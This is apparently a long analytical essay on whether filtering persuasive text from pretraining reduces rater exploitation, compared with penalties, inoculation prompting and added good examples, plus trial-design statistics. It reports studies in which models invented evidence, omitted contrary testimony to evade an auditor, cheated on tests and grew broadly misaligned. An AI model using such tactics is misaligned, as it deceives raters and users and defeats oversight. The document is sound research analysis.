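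Critics can fail in the same way. A developer that relies on one AI judge gives the model a fixed set of weaknesses, which the model can discover by trying many answers during training. Using people and AI together makes this harder, because an answer has to mislead both. That works only if people don't simply copy the AI's verdict, as many seem to have done when they could see it.

Rating costs also recur. Each new model makes different mistakes, so old ratings may not cover the ways it misleads raters, and a developer that trains four models a year could pay the $1 million four times. Critics and simulators need updating too. A developer can reuse a filter's classifier more easily, but the loss of usefulness from filtering recurs with every answer the model gives.

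Even with better rating protocols, misleading arguments will keep earning approval on questions that neither raters nor automatic checks can settle, so these questions provide the strongest case for persuasion filtering. On other questions, better rating would leave less exploitation for the filter to prevent, so the filter would have to prevent a larger share of it to be justified.

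## Could other changes to training achieve it for less?

Other changes to training could probably reduce rater exploitation more than filtering persuasion data would, and with fewer drawbacks, though nobody appears to have tested any of them on human raters. A developer can penalise misleading arguments during feedback training, change the instructions a model sees while it trains, or add examples of good behaviour to its training text. These changes all leave persuasive writing in the pretraining data, so the model can still learn useful tasks such as writing a cover letter.

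### Penalising misleading arguments

The closest experiment is in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, by Boyi Wei and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Princeton University. They built a game from trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model plays the prosecutor, who receives a numbered list of evidence from the real case and argues for conviction over three rounds. After each round, another model, playing the juror, reports how likely it is that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutors were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the juror was a larger Qwen model.

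The researchers first rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for raising the juror's belief in guilt. Against a stubborn juror, whose belief in guilt started at 10%, training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger one. The number of different misaligned strategies per game increased by more than 25%, and fabricated claims more than quadrupled. In a case about a sailor's stolen clothes, set decades before surveillance cameras existed, the trained model cited surveillance video from a pub.

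The reward did not depend on whether an argument was honest, so honest arguments could have earned it too. In 8,800 games, false information and misrepresentation were among the strategies most strongly associated with a large rise in belief, but logical argument was also positively associated with one.

Wei and colleagues then tried to prevent the misbehaviour before reinforcement learning began. They gave the models written rules listing the allowed strategies. They also fine-tuned some models on 614 games in which a prosecutor broke none of the rules.

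| Preparation | Fall in misaligned strategies, 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Rules and clean games played by the same model | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Rules and clean games played by GPT-5.4-mini | 45.1% | 16.4% |

These gains shrank quickly once training rewarded only persuasion, although models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the others. A model could still break the rules after acknowledging them in its reasoning. In one game, a model wrote in its reasoning that it would avoid every forbidden strategy, then in its argument gave a letter a date that appeared nowhere in the evidence.

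Penalties worked better. An auditor model checked each game for 11 misaligned strategies, and the reward (leaving out a small bonus for correct formatting) became:

reward = rise in the juror's belief − 0.3 × number of misaligned strategies used

A stubborn juror's belief can rise by at most 0.9, so using three misaligned strategies cancels even the largest possible gain. The table shows the results after 200 training steps.

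| Preparation before penalties | Model | Fall in misaligned strategies | Improvement in persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 4B | 56.7% | 27.3% |
| Rules | 8B | 55.3% | 26.0% |
| Rules and GPT-5.4-mini games | 4B | 72.1% | 31.0% |
| Rules and GPT-5.4-mini games | 8B | 60.5% | 48.5% |

Without penalties, persuasion improved by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one, so the penalties removed well over half of the improvement. That loss is serious for a model meant to win arguments, but it matters less for an assistant that is supposed to give correct answers.

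The paper doesn't state the baseline for these percentages. For persuasion it must be the model before reinforcement learning, because a 27% improvement on the 86-point rise would exceed the maximum of 90 points. The falls in misaligned strategies probably have the same baseline. If so, these percentages understate the benefit. For example, if a model used 100 misaligned strategies before training, 125 after ordinary training and 43 after training with penalties, the fall would be 57% from the starting model but 66% from the model the developer would otherwise have released.

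### Why the same penalties might work less well on raters

No humans served as jurors in these games. The juror's instructions stated that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, which made inventing evidence unusually effective. A hurried rater may be unable to check a statistic, but has not been told that it is genuine.

Most of the reduction came from coercive strategies, such as telling the juror what probability to report. False information and misrepresentation matter more for rater exploitation, and they were harder to reduce. This may be partly because the penalty counts each kind of strategy only once per game, so a model that has invented one witness can invent more without further penalty. A developer could try penalizing each false claim instead.

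The same model both set the penalties and measured the results, so some of the improvement could come from prosecutors learning what the auditor missed. Human annotators agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts, but they reviewed only 30 games, none from models that had completed all 200 steps with penalties. The pattern still held when a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, played the juror, and in games about house viewings and nutrition advice.

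A rough estimate of *r* can start from the 60% of a general assistant's exploitation that depends on argument. If an auditor could recognise half of that, and penalties prevented half of what it recognised, *r* would be 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15%. That is almost four times the middle guess of 4% for the widest persuasion filter. If the auditor could recognise only a tenth, *r* would be 3%, still above the middle guess of 1% for the research filter.

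The auditing itself would be cheap. If feedback training produces a million answers and each needs 11 checks at a tenth of a cent, the total is $11,000, the value of 2,200 good answers at $5 each. Even a product that gives only a million answers a day would lose the equivalent of 0.06 good answers in 10,000 over a year, compared with 55 for filtering a planned pretraining run.

The larger loss would come from an auditor that misclassifies honest advocacy as manipulation. If that made the model 1% less useful in a tenth of conversations, the loss would be 10 good answers in 10,000, half the estimate for the research filter. A developer who noticed the problem could lower the penalty in the next training run, because it is part of the reward.

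### Rewarding honesty

Wei and colleagues also trained models to recognise fabricated claims, including their own. The models became almost perfectly accurate at this but used about as many misaligned strategies as before. Recognising a false claim evidently isn't enough to stop a model from making it when the model is still rewarded for doing so.

That ability might still be useful for confessions. After each answer, a developer could ask the model whether it had invented anything and reward a truthful reply without changing the answer's score. The model would then face no penalty for admitting a fabrication, and the developer could send that answer to a human expert. But a model can only confess to fabrications it can detect, and training for persuasion made the Qwen models worse at detecting their own. Detection training might correct that, but someone would have to test whether it makes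 confessions reliable.

OpenAI tested reinforcement learning that rewards beneficial traits more generally, and reports improvement on more than 80% of benchmarks unlike the training tasks, compared with a model that used the same amount of computation. Training only on health conversations also reduced deception and reward hacking in other areas. These results suggest a developer needn't list every misleading tactic in advance. But the 80% figure doesn't give a value for *r*, because it counts how many benchmarks improved, not by how much.

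Evidence on sycophancy in current models is harder to turn into an effect size. Developers change many things between models, so outsiders can't attribute the improvements reported in system cards to a particular fix. Anthropic has had AI agents devise post-training methods for ten common failures, including sycophancy and deception. The methods improved scores on safety benchmarks while preserving capability. The best one beat ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. If agents can find such fixes routinely, trying another one will usually be much quicker than pretraining another model.

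### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Another option is inoculation prompting, which means requesting the unwanted behaviour during training. For example, developers could add an instruction to every training prompt to convince the reader whether or not the answer is right. A misleading argument would then be an example of following instructions, so training on it might do less to change how the model behaves without that instruction.

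*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the technique on sycophancy in Gemma 2B, a very small model. In the training examples, users proposed correct answers to maths problems and the model praised them. A model trained on these examples also tends to agree with users who are wrong. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this tendency, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the same kind of problem. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction much less effective, so a developer would have to test the wording.

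In their test most relevant to persuasion, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on 24,000 Reddit replies that were both persuasive and toxic. Asking for a mean and disrespectful reply during training made the model's later replies less toxic and slightly more persuasive, as judged by other AI systems. A developer would hope the same method could preserve a model's ability to advocate without teaching it to deceive. However, preliminary results suggested that the protection weakened with longer training.

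Those experiments trained models to imitate examples. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used reinforcement learning instead, and reports that two small models exploited a loophole in nearly every training attempt but hardly ever after the researchers removed the inoculating instruction. If rater exploitation worked the same way, *r* could be close to 100%, but a loophole in a program is much easier to define than a misleading argument.

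Inoculation can also stop narrow misbehaviour from spreading. Models that learn to cheat on programming tests sometimes become deceptive in unrelated situations, a problem called emergent misalignment. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model programming problems with incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. Models trained with prompts that described cheating as acceptable still learned to cheat, but they scored about as well on tests of wider misbehaviour as models that had never learned to cheat. Another team found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested.

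In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) report that training with one general instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", almost completely prevented emergent misalignment from three sets of training data. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that the bad behaviour could return when a later prompt resembled the one used in training. After inoculation with this instruction, even a prompt describing the model as a direct, honest assistant could bring it back.

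Training on a model's own answers, as feedback training does, seems to make an inoculating instruction less likely to trigger misaligned answers after training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under such an instruction. When they repeated the exact instruction after training, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Similar and opposite instructions had no such effect on the version trained on its own answers. But not every model showed this advantage.

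This weakness could be a problem for persuasion, because users rarely ask an assistant to be malicious but often ask it to make a letter more convincing. If the inoculating instruction were "convince the reader by any means", such requests might bring back the misleading tactics in the conversations where they would work best. A developer would need an instruction that explicitly mentions deceiving the reader, and would have to test the model on ordinary requests for persuasive writing.

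### Adding good examples to the training text

A developer can add examples of good behaviour instead of removing examples of bad behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining*, by Cameron Tice and colleagues, compares these options for text about AI systems rather than persuasion. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary data, another on data without most discussion of AI, and a third on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems faced a difficult choice and behaved well.

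Each test question described a situation and offered one good and one bad option for what an AI assistant would do. The researchers had written documents about situations similar to those in one set of questions but not the other.

| Pretraining data | Bad choices, questions covered by the added documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
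| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering alone reduced bad choices by 31% on the first set and 45% on the second, while adding examples reduced them by 80% and 85%. Simple memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because the effect also appeared on questions without matching documents. But a model picking options at random would choose the bad one half the time, so these scores may partly reflect how well each model understood what an assistant was supposed to do.

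Tice and colleagues conclude that developers may get more from adding good examples than from trying to remove every problematic one. However, the average score on their seven capability tests fell further with examples added throughout (from 49% to 45%) than with filtering (from 49% to 48%). The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so some of that difference may be chance.

Added examples are much faster to revise. A full training run took about 20,000 chip-hours, or $60,000 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier. The researchers got most of the benefit by adding 1 billion tokens at the end of training, half synthetic documents and half ordinary text. After post-training, that model made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on good examples throughout. At the same cost per token, the last billion tokens would cost a little over $100, excluding the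 cost of writing the documents.

The benefit may not carry over to commercial models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar experiment on a model resembling its o4-mini, with the documents added during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The good examples did not improve behaviour in more realistic chats and agent tasks, and the effects of bad examples tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed, since other researchers have found effects that survived reinforcement learning.

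Adding documents can even backfire. Before reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny also trained the Llama model on about 56,000 synthetic documents containing their message that cheating was acceptable. The model then expressed approval of cheating, even when they challenged it. After it learned to cheat, however, it became more misaligned than a model not trained on the documents, with average misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model trained on many documents praising honest argument might likewise endorse honesty and still learn to mislead raters.

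Training on both documents about the desired conduct and examples of it looks more promising. Anthropic trained two 32-billion-parameter models on documents explaining how they should behave, then fine-tuned them on answers that demonstrated this behaviour. Misaligned behaviour in tests of AI agents fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither method alone reduced it nearly as much. For rater exploitation, a developer could write documents about why an assistant should admit uncertainty, then fine-tune the model on answers that do so.

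### How the remedies compare

The effects below come from different tests, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. The figures for filtering are the middle guesses from earlier sections.

| Remedy | Effect | Main cost | Durability | How soon a developer can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | 55–72% fewer misaligned strategies | Less persuasive answers | Lasted 200 steps while penalties continued | Next feedback training run |
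| Inoculation prompts | Cheating fell from nearly 100% to almost none | Finding wording that works | Similar prompts can bring the behaviour back | Next feedback training run |
| Added examples | Bad choices fell from 45% to 9% | Up to 4 points on capability tests | Mixed results after reinforcement learning | Next late-stage training run |
| Persuasion filtering | 0.3–4% less exploitation | 2–175 good answers in 10,000 | About a third of the initial effect survives | Next pretraining run |

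Models develop new ways to mislead people, and a developer can update penalties faster than a pretraining filter to deal with them. Suppose raters discover that a model has started inventing quotations from court rulings. The developer could add that behaviour to the auditor's list of penalised behaviours and train again within weeks. To use filtering instead, it would first have to work out which documents taught the behaviour, if any did, and then wait for the next pretraining run.

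### What filtering could still add

All these remedies require a developer to know what it is trying to prevent. An auditor has to recognise a misleading argument to penalise it, and an inoculating instruction has to describe the behaviour. A persuasion filter needs a definition of persuasive text, but nobody has to catch the model misleading a rater. This is the best argument for using a filter alongside the other remedies.

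Penalties could also teach a model to mislead people in less obvious ways. Suppose 10 answers in 100 contain an invented statistic and one other misleads by quoting selectively, but the auditor detects only the invented statistics. Penalties might eliminate those 10 answers, but raters would still approve of selective quotation, and training could increase it from one answer to eight. The auditor would report that no misleading answers remained, when the number had only fallen from 11 to eight.

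The Old Bailey game shows how this could happen. In the case of the stolen clothes, a penalised model used real evidence to raise the juror's belief in guilt from 10% to 82% in two rounds. It omitted one witness's testimony that she had put the bag in a different room from the one where a constable found the clothes. The 11 forbidden strategies did not include leaving out evidence, and the game let the prosecutor choose what to reveal. A medical assistant that left out the evidence against a treatment could mislead a rater in the same way.

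A filter might not prevent a model from arguing selectively, because selective argument is so common in ordinary text. Filtering would help most with tactics that are hard for an auditor to recognise and rare enough in the training data for a filter to remove most examples, but few tactics seem likely to meet both conditions.

Filtering may also have an advantage in open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. The developer can't keep applying penalties after release, and further training may undo their effects. Someone who adapts the model to summarise contracts, for example, might unintentionally make it more misleading. If filtering had left the model with less persuasive skill, that training would have less to bring back.

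This protects much less against someone who wants a manipulative model, since fine-tuning could probably restore a persuasive style quickly. But post-training isn't always fragile. OpenAI reports that rewarding beneficial traits made its models more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, though it hasn't isolated the reason.

The filter that Tice and colleagues tested added little when combined with good examples, perhaps because the examples had left little to improve. It might add more to a weaker remedy.

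They also found that a model whose pretraining data included extra stories of AI misbehaviour behaved better after post-training than the model trained on ordinary data. As with the models trained on 4chan text, some exposure to bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to correct, so a persuasion filter could make later penalties less effective.

As a compromise, Tice and colleagues suggest removing only especially harmful text about AI, adding good examples and putting the remaining bad ones in context. A developer could do the same for persuasion by keeping a scam script but adding an explanation of how the trick works and why it harms the victim. The model might then still recognise such a scam when a user receives one. But the explanation might not change how the model behaves. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, the model repeated the lesson of its documents without applying it,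 so the developer would have to measure what happened after feedback training.

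## How should a developer decide while the effect is uncertain?

A developer can measure *r* only by training models with and without the filter and asking people to judge the models' answers. Even a careful experiment would leave *r* uncertain for four reasons. Raters make mistakes, and two training runs on the same data produce different models. The small models a developer can afford to test may not behave like the large one it sells, and the test may miss new ways of misleading people. Collecting more judgements reduces only the uncertainty from raters' mistakes.

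### How many judgements does a test need?

Suppose raters accept 65% of an unfiltered model's wrong answers, as they did after feedback training in the main experiment by Wen and colleagues. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real fall and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The approximate number of judgements is then:

judgements per model = 7.85 × [*f*₁(1 − *f*₁) + *f*₂(1 − *f*₂)] / (*f*₁ − *f*₂)²

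Here *f*₁ is the rater false positive rate without the filter, *f*₂ is the rate with it, and the constant 7.85 comes from the chosen standard. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the same kind of approximation.

The table assumes a rate of 41% before feedback training, so *r* is the fall divided by a 24-point rise. The costs are based on $50 an hour and 25 judgements an hour, the pace that *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing models' fairness, uses in its budget plan.

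| Rates to tell apart | *r* | Judgements per model | Cost for two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% and 45% | 83% | 95 | $400 |
| 65% and 60% | 21% | 1,470 | $6,000 |
| 65% and 64% | 4% | 36,000 | $144,000 |
| 65% and 64.76% | 1% | 620,000 | $2.5 million |

Wen and colleagues compared about 100 wrong answers from each version of their model. That was enough to detect a 24-point rise, but a test of that size would usually miss a change much smaller than 20 points. The middle guesses for *r* in a deployed model are 4% for the widest filter and 1% for the research filter, so a realistic test would need far more judgements.

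The developer would probably need even more judgements than the formula gives, because it includes only judgements of wrong answers. Raters who saw only wrong answers would soon learn to reject everything, so the developer would also have to mix in correct answers and pay for those judgements.

The formula also assumes that judgements are independent. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) shows that on one reading test, accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error (the typical size of the random error in a score). A developer would need nine times as many judgements to make up for that. Raters cause a similar problem, because one gullible person may accept many wrong answers. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that tracking raters across items raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100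 in one dataset.

The developer needs fewer judgements if both models are asked the same questions, because some questions are hard for any model. If the two sets of judgements have a correlation of 0.3, the developer needs about 30% fewer.

Collecting more judgements won't settle how harmful an answer is if experts disagree because they apply different principles. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses. They disagreed most about the highest-stakes items. A developer should therefore measure *r* on questions with known answers and estimate *h* separately.

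### Why one pair of models is not enough

A million judgements of one filtered and one unfiltered model would show precisely how the two models differ, but not whether the filter caused the difference. Similarly, a school that tried a new textbook in one class and kept the old one in another couldn't tell whether the textbook caused a difference in scores, however many exams it set.

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters several times on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the random order of the documents. For some datasets, the standard deviation in accuracy between runs was as high as 2 percentage points on most tests.

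Training runs also occasionally go badly wrong. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five model sizes. Most gave consistent scores, but two of the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, were outliers. At that rate, a developer who trained one filtered and one unfiltered model would have a 36% chance of getting at least one outlier.

Feedback training may add more variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that repeating the same fine-tuning on a small Llama model gave harmfulness scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.82.

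Suppose that models trained the same way have false positive rates with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two such models' rates has a standard deviation of 3 × √2 = 4.2 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of 5 points or more about a quarter of the time, so a single pair can't show that a filter caused a 5-point fall. Detecting a fall of that size reliably would take about eight pairs, and a 1-point fall would take about 140.

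At the earlier estimate of $60,000 to pretrain a 6.9-billion-parameter model, eight pairs of models cost $960,000 and 140 pairs cost about $17 million. The judgements needed to detect a 5-point fall cost only about $6,000, so a developer may be tempted to buy more judgements instead of training more models.

Repeating only the last part of training gives little information about how much separate runs would vary, because the resulting models share most of their training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a model that had completed 90% of its pretraining and finished it three times with different data. The average test score had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, but fully separate runs could vary more. Repeating only feedback training would have the same weakness.

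Some effects vary much less between training runs than others. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a short stage of training on artificial data before ordinary pretraining. In three runs with 3-billion-parameter models, average scores on general tests rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, while the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. Similarly, training a few pairs of models with and without a filter might be enough to estimate its effect on general usefulness but not its effect on rater exploitation.

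A developer can get a rough idea of how much results vary between training runs from how much scores fluctuate near the end of one run, before paying for repeated runs. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, varying either their starting values or the order of their data. Tests whose scores fluctuated more near the end of a single run also varied more between runs. Nobody appears to have checked whether this holds for rater exploitation after feedback training.

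### Do small models predict large ones?

Magnusson and colleagues mainly studied whether a developer can choose pretraining data by testing it on small models. They trained models of 14 sizes on 25 datasets and compared every pair of datasets. Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which dataset would be better for a billion-parameter model about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

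This is useful evidence that small experiments can work, but a commercial model is far larger than a billion parameters. Many of the datasets also differed from each other more than filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data might. Results from small models predicted scores well on easy science questions but poorly on questions about social situations, which are probably closer to persuasion.

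A small change in how the models train can also reverse the result. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared two versions of a dataset, one with more duplicates removed. Slightly raising the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, changed which version looked better. With a tiny learning rate, small models ranked 23 datasets almost exactly as larger models did, but the rankings were based on how well the models predicted text. A model trained at such a low rate probably couldn't argue well enough to mislead a rater, so this method may help estimate *c* but not *r*.

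Tests on small models could also underestimate how much filtering reduces usefulness. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested five common filters for low-quality web text. The filters helped when computation was limited, but with enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered text. Larger models could learn something even from documents with shuffled words. If this applies to persuasive text, a small model might lose almost nothing from a filter that noticeably harms a large one.

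The opposite error is possible for *r*, since Rathi and Radford found that filtering removed medical knowledge more effectively as models grew. A small trial could therefore underestimate both the benefit and the cost. Some measures depend less on scale. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that its measure of data quality changed only mildly between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters. A developer should test at least two model sizes to see whether the effects change.

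The models must also be able to do the task. Rathi and Radford tried their question-answering tests on models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters, but even the unfiltered models were too weak to show whether filtering had worked. The billion-parameter models that Li and colleagues trained would cost under $600 each at the price assumed earlier, so 140 pairs would cost less than $170,000. That money would be wasted if none of the models could write a convincing argument about a long passage.

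More detailed measurements can help. When Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability that small models assigned to correct programs, instead of counting correct programs, their predictions on two programming tests improved from little better than guessing to about 80% accurate. A rater could similarly score how likely an answer is to be right, from 0 to 100, instead of accepting or rejecting it.

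### Tactics that a test misses

An automated detector that works on one kind of deception may fail on another. Wen and colleagues tested probes, which are meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes worked on models deliberately trained to deceive, but did not generalise to a model that had learned to mislead raters during ordinary feedback training.

Counting the wrong answers that people accept avoids this problem, but it covers only the questions in the test. A model might explain short stories honestly and still mislead people about contracts. The developer can save some kinds of question for the end of the experiment, then have experts read the wrong answers that raters accepted. Even then, the developer can't use a sample-size formula to work out how many tactics for misleading raters remain undiscovered.

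### Should a developer take the gamble?

Suppose filtering has a 20% chance of working, and that it gains 10 units of value if it works and loses 3 if it doesn't. Leaving the data in gains and loses nothing.

| Choice | If filtering works | If it doesn't | Expected value | Worst result | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | +10 | −3 | −0.4 | −3 | 3 |
| Don't filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

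The expected value of filtering is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4, so a developer who maximises expected value would not filter. A developer who uses the maximin rule, which chooses the option whose worst result is least bad, would not filter either.

Minimax regret, a rule the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, leads to the opposite choice. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (Manski, 2019) defines regret as the difference between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved. If filtering would have worked, a developer who didn't filter has a regret of 10. If filtering fails, a developer who filtered has a regret of 3. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is filtering.

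Manski says there is no clearly best way to choose between two options when neither is better in every case. Minimax regret is attractive when nobody can give a credible probability, but because it ignores probabilities, it would lead a developer to filter even if the chance of success were one in a million. For persuasion filtering, indirect evidence rules out some probabilities, so expected value is the better starting point.

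Filtering breaks even at a probability of 3/13, or about 23%. No one can use evidence from biology filters and political persuasion to tell a 20% chance from a 25% chance, so the developer should consider getting better evidence before deciding.

### What is a trial worth?

In *Applied statistical decision theory* (1961), Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed methods for deciding how much to spend on information. The simplest calculation gives the value of knowing the answer for certain.

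With perfect information, the developer would filter only if filtering worked, for an expected gain of 0.2 × 10 = 2.0. Without it, the developer's best choice is not to filter, which gains nothing. Perfect information is therefore worth 2.0. As *The Value of Perfect Information* explains, no information about the effect can be worth more than this, and a real trial is worth less because it can be wrong.

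If the developer filters only when the trial recommends it, the trial is worth:

0.2 × (chance of approving a filter that works) × 10 − 0.8 × (chance of approving one that doesn't) × 3

A trial that approves 80% of working filters and 5% of useless ones is worth 1.48 units, while one that approves 60% of working filters and 40% of useless ones is worth only 0.24. If a unit is $1 million, the $960,000 experiment with eight pairs would be worth running at the higher accuracy but not at the lower one. The $17 million experiment would cost more than even perfect information is worth.

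If a trial delays a useful filter by a year, the developer loses part of the gain of 10. A trial is also no use if no plausible result would change the decision. If *r\** is 40% and nobody believes *r* could be above 25%, the developer can reject the filter without a trial.

### Which mistake is easier to undo?

A developer who regrets filtering can train the model on the missing text later. This may be slow for specialised knowledge, since the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data hadn't fully recovered after 305 million tokens of biology text. But that is about 1/1,800 of the text used to pretrain them, so a developer could use much more.

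A developer who regrets not filtering has a harder problem, because the only way to filter a finished model's pretraining data is to pretrain it again. Researchers have tried to make finished models forget dangerous material through unlearning, but Rathi and Radford cite several studies in which a few steps of further training brought it back. In their own experiments, filtering withstood such training ten times better than a leading unlearning method. Those tests restored the knowledge deliberately, which ordinary users can't do, though feedback training could have a similar effect by accident.

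Being able to restore the filtered text makes filtering more attractive under uncertainty. If the developer in the example could restore it soon after discovering that filtering had failed, the loss would fall from 3 to 1, and the expected value of filtering would rise from −0.4 to 1.2. The chance of success needed to break even would fall from 23% to 9%.

Being able to restore the filtered text helps only if the developer discovers that filtering has failed. A developer who never compares the filtered model with an unfiltered one may not notice that users are getting slightly worse advice about salaries, or that raters are still accepting bad arguments. Restoring the text also doesn't undo any harm done in the meantime. And a company that pretrains a new model every year can reverse its decision at the next one, whether or not it chose to filter.

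The developer could train a copy of the filtered model on the removed text, as O'Brien proposed. This would provide two models to compare and choose between, for little more than the cost of training one. The comparison would be imperfect because a model trained on persuasive text only at the end may learn it differently from one trained on it throughout.

### A staged procedure

A developer can limit its spending by stopping as soon as the evidence rules out filtering.

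1. **Set the bar.** Before any test, the developer should write down its estimates of *p*, *h* and *c*, the resulting *r\**, and the rule it will use to decide. It should also choose one main measure of exploitation. If it compares three filters on five measures and none has any effect, there is about a 54% chance that at least one of 15 independent comparisons will look significant at the 5% level. *evalci* can correct for this by counting every comparison, not just the ones a researcher wants to report. *Qistas* also recommends fixing the budget for human judgements first and fitting the number of test items to it.

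2. **Try the cheaper remedies.** The developer should improve its rating protocols, add penalties for misleading arguments, then measure *p* again and recalculate *r\**. If *r\** is now above 100%, the developer can stop here.

3. **Train pairs of small models.** Each pair should use the same amount of text and the same settings, and both models should get the best of the cheaper remedies. The developer should estimate *c* again from these models, then have raters judge them after feedback training, without knowing which is which. Testing them earlier could be misleading, since later training eroded the benefits of clean examples in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* and of filtering in *Alignment Pretraining*. Tice and colleagues conclude that the small gain from filtering did not justify its complexity or the risk of losing useful data.

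4. **Scale up only if *r* clears the bar.** The lower bound of the confidence interval for *r* should be above *r\** before the developer filters the data for its main product. If the result is promising but unclear, the developer could train more pairs or a few larger models, provided that the information is worth their cost.

### The lower bound or the mean?

Suppose eight pairs show an average fall of 5 points, from 65% to 60%, with a standard error of 1.5 points. The best estimate of *r* is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 36%. If the threshold *r\** is 10%, the best estimate exceeds it, but the interval also includes values below it.

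Manski's work supports using the mean. He argues that conventional 5% tests are generally a poor way to choose between treatments because they favour the existing treatment without considering how much harm each mistake would do. He notes that choosing the treatment with the best average result comes close to minimising the maximum regret in common trial designs. In the invented gamble, filtering was worthwhile whenever its chance of success exceeded 23%, so a developer who demanded near certainty would turn down many gambles worth taking.

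A good argument for more caution here is that the developer had reasons to expect a small effect before the trial. Suppose its earlier estimate of *r* was 4%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Weighting that estimate and the trial result by their precision gives a combined estimate of about 9%, just below the bar. The mean of a noisy trial is especially likely to be too high if the developer tested several filters and picked the one with the largest measured effect.

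The interval also leaves out errors from using small models and missing new tactics, which more data of the same kind may not reduce. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) gives an example with observational data in which a decision rule's maximum regret rose from about 0.34 with 25 observations to 0.40 with 100. Requiring the lower bound to exceed *r\** leaves some room for errors that the trial can't measure, though nobody knows whether that is enough.

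A developer doesn't have to use a 95% interval. In this example, it could be 80% confident that *r* is above about 15%, which would be above the threshold for filtering. An 80% standard may be sensible if the developer can restore the text cheaply and chooses the standard before seeing the result. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2022), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, propose varying the share of people who receive a treatment according to the strength of the evidence for it. A developer with both filtered and unfiltered versions of a model could similarly give the filtered one to a fifth of its users at first.

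If the eight pairs showed no difference, the interval would still include values of *r* up to about 15%. A developer could then reject a filter that had to remove 20% of exploitation to be justified, but would learn almost nothing about one that had to remove only 2%.
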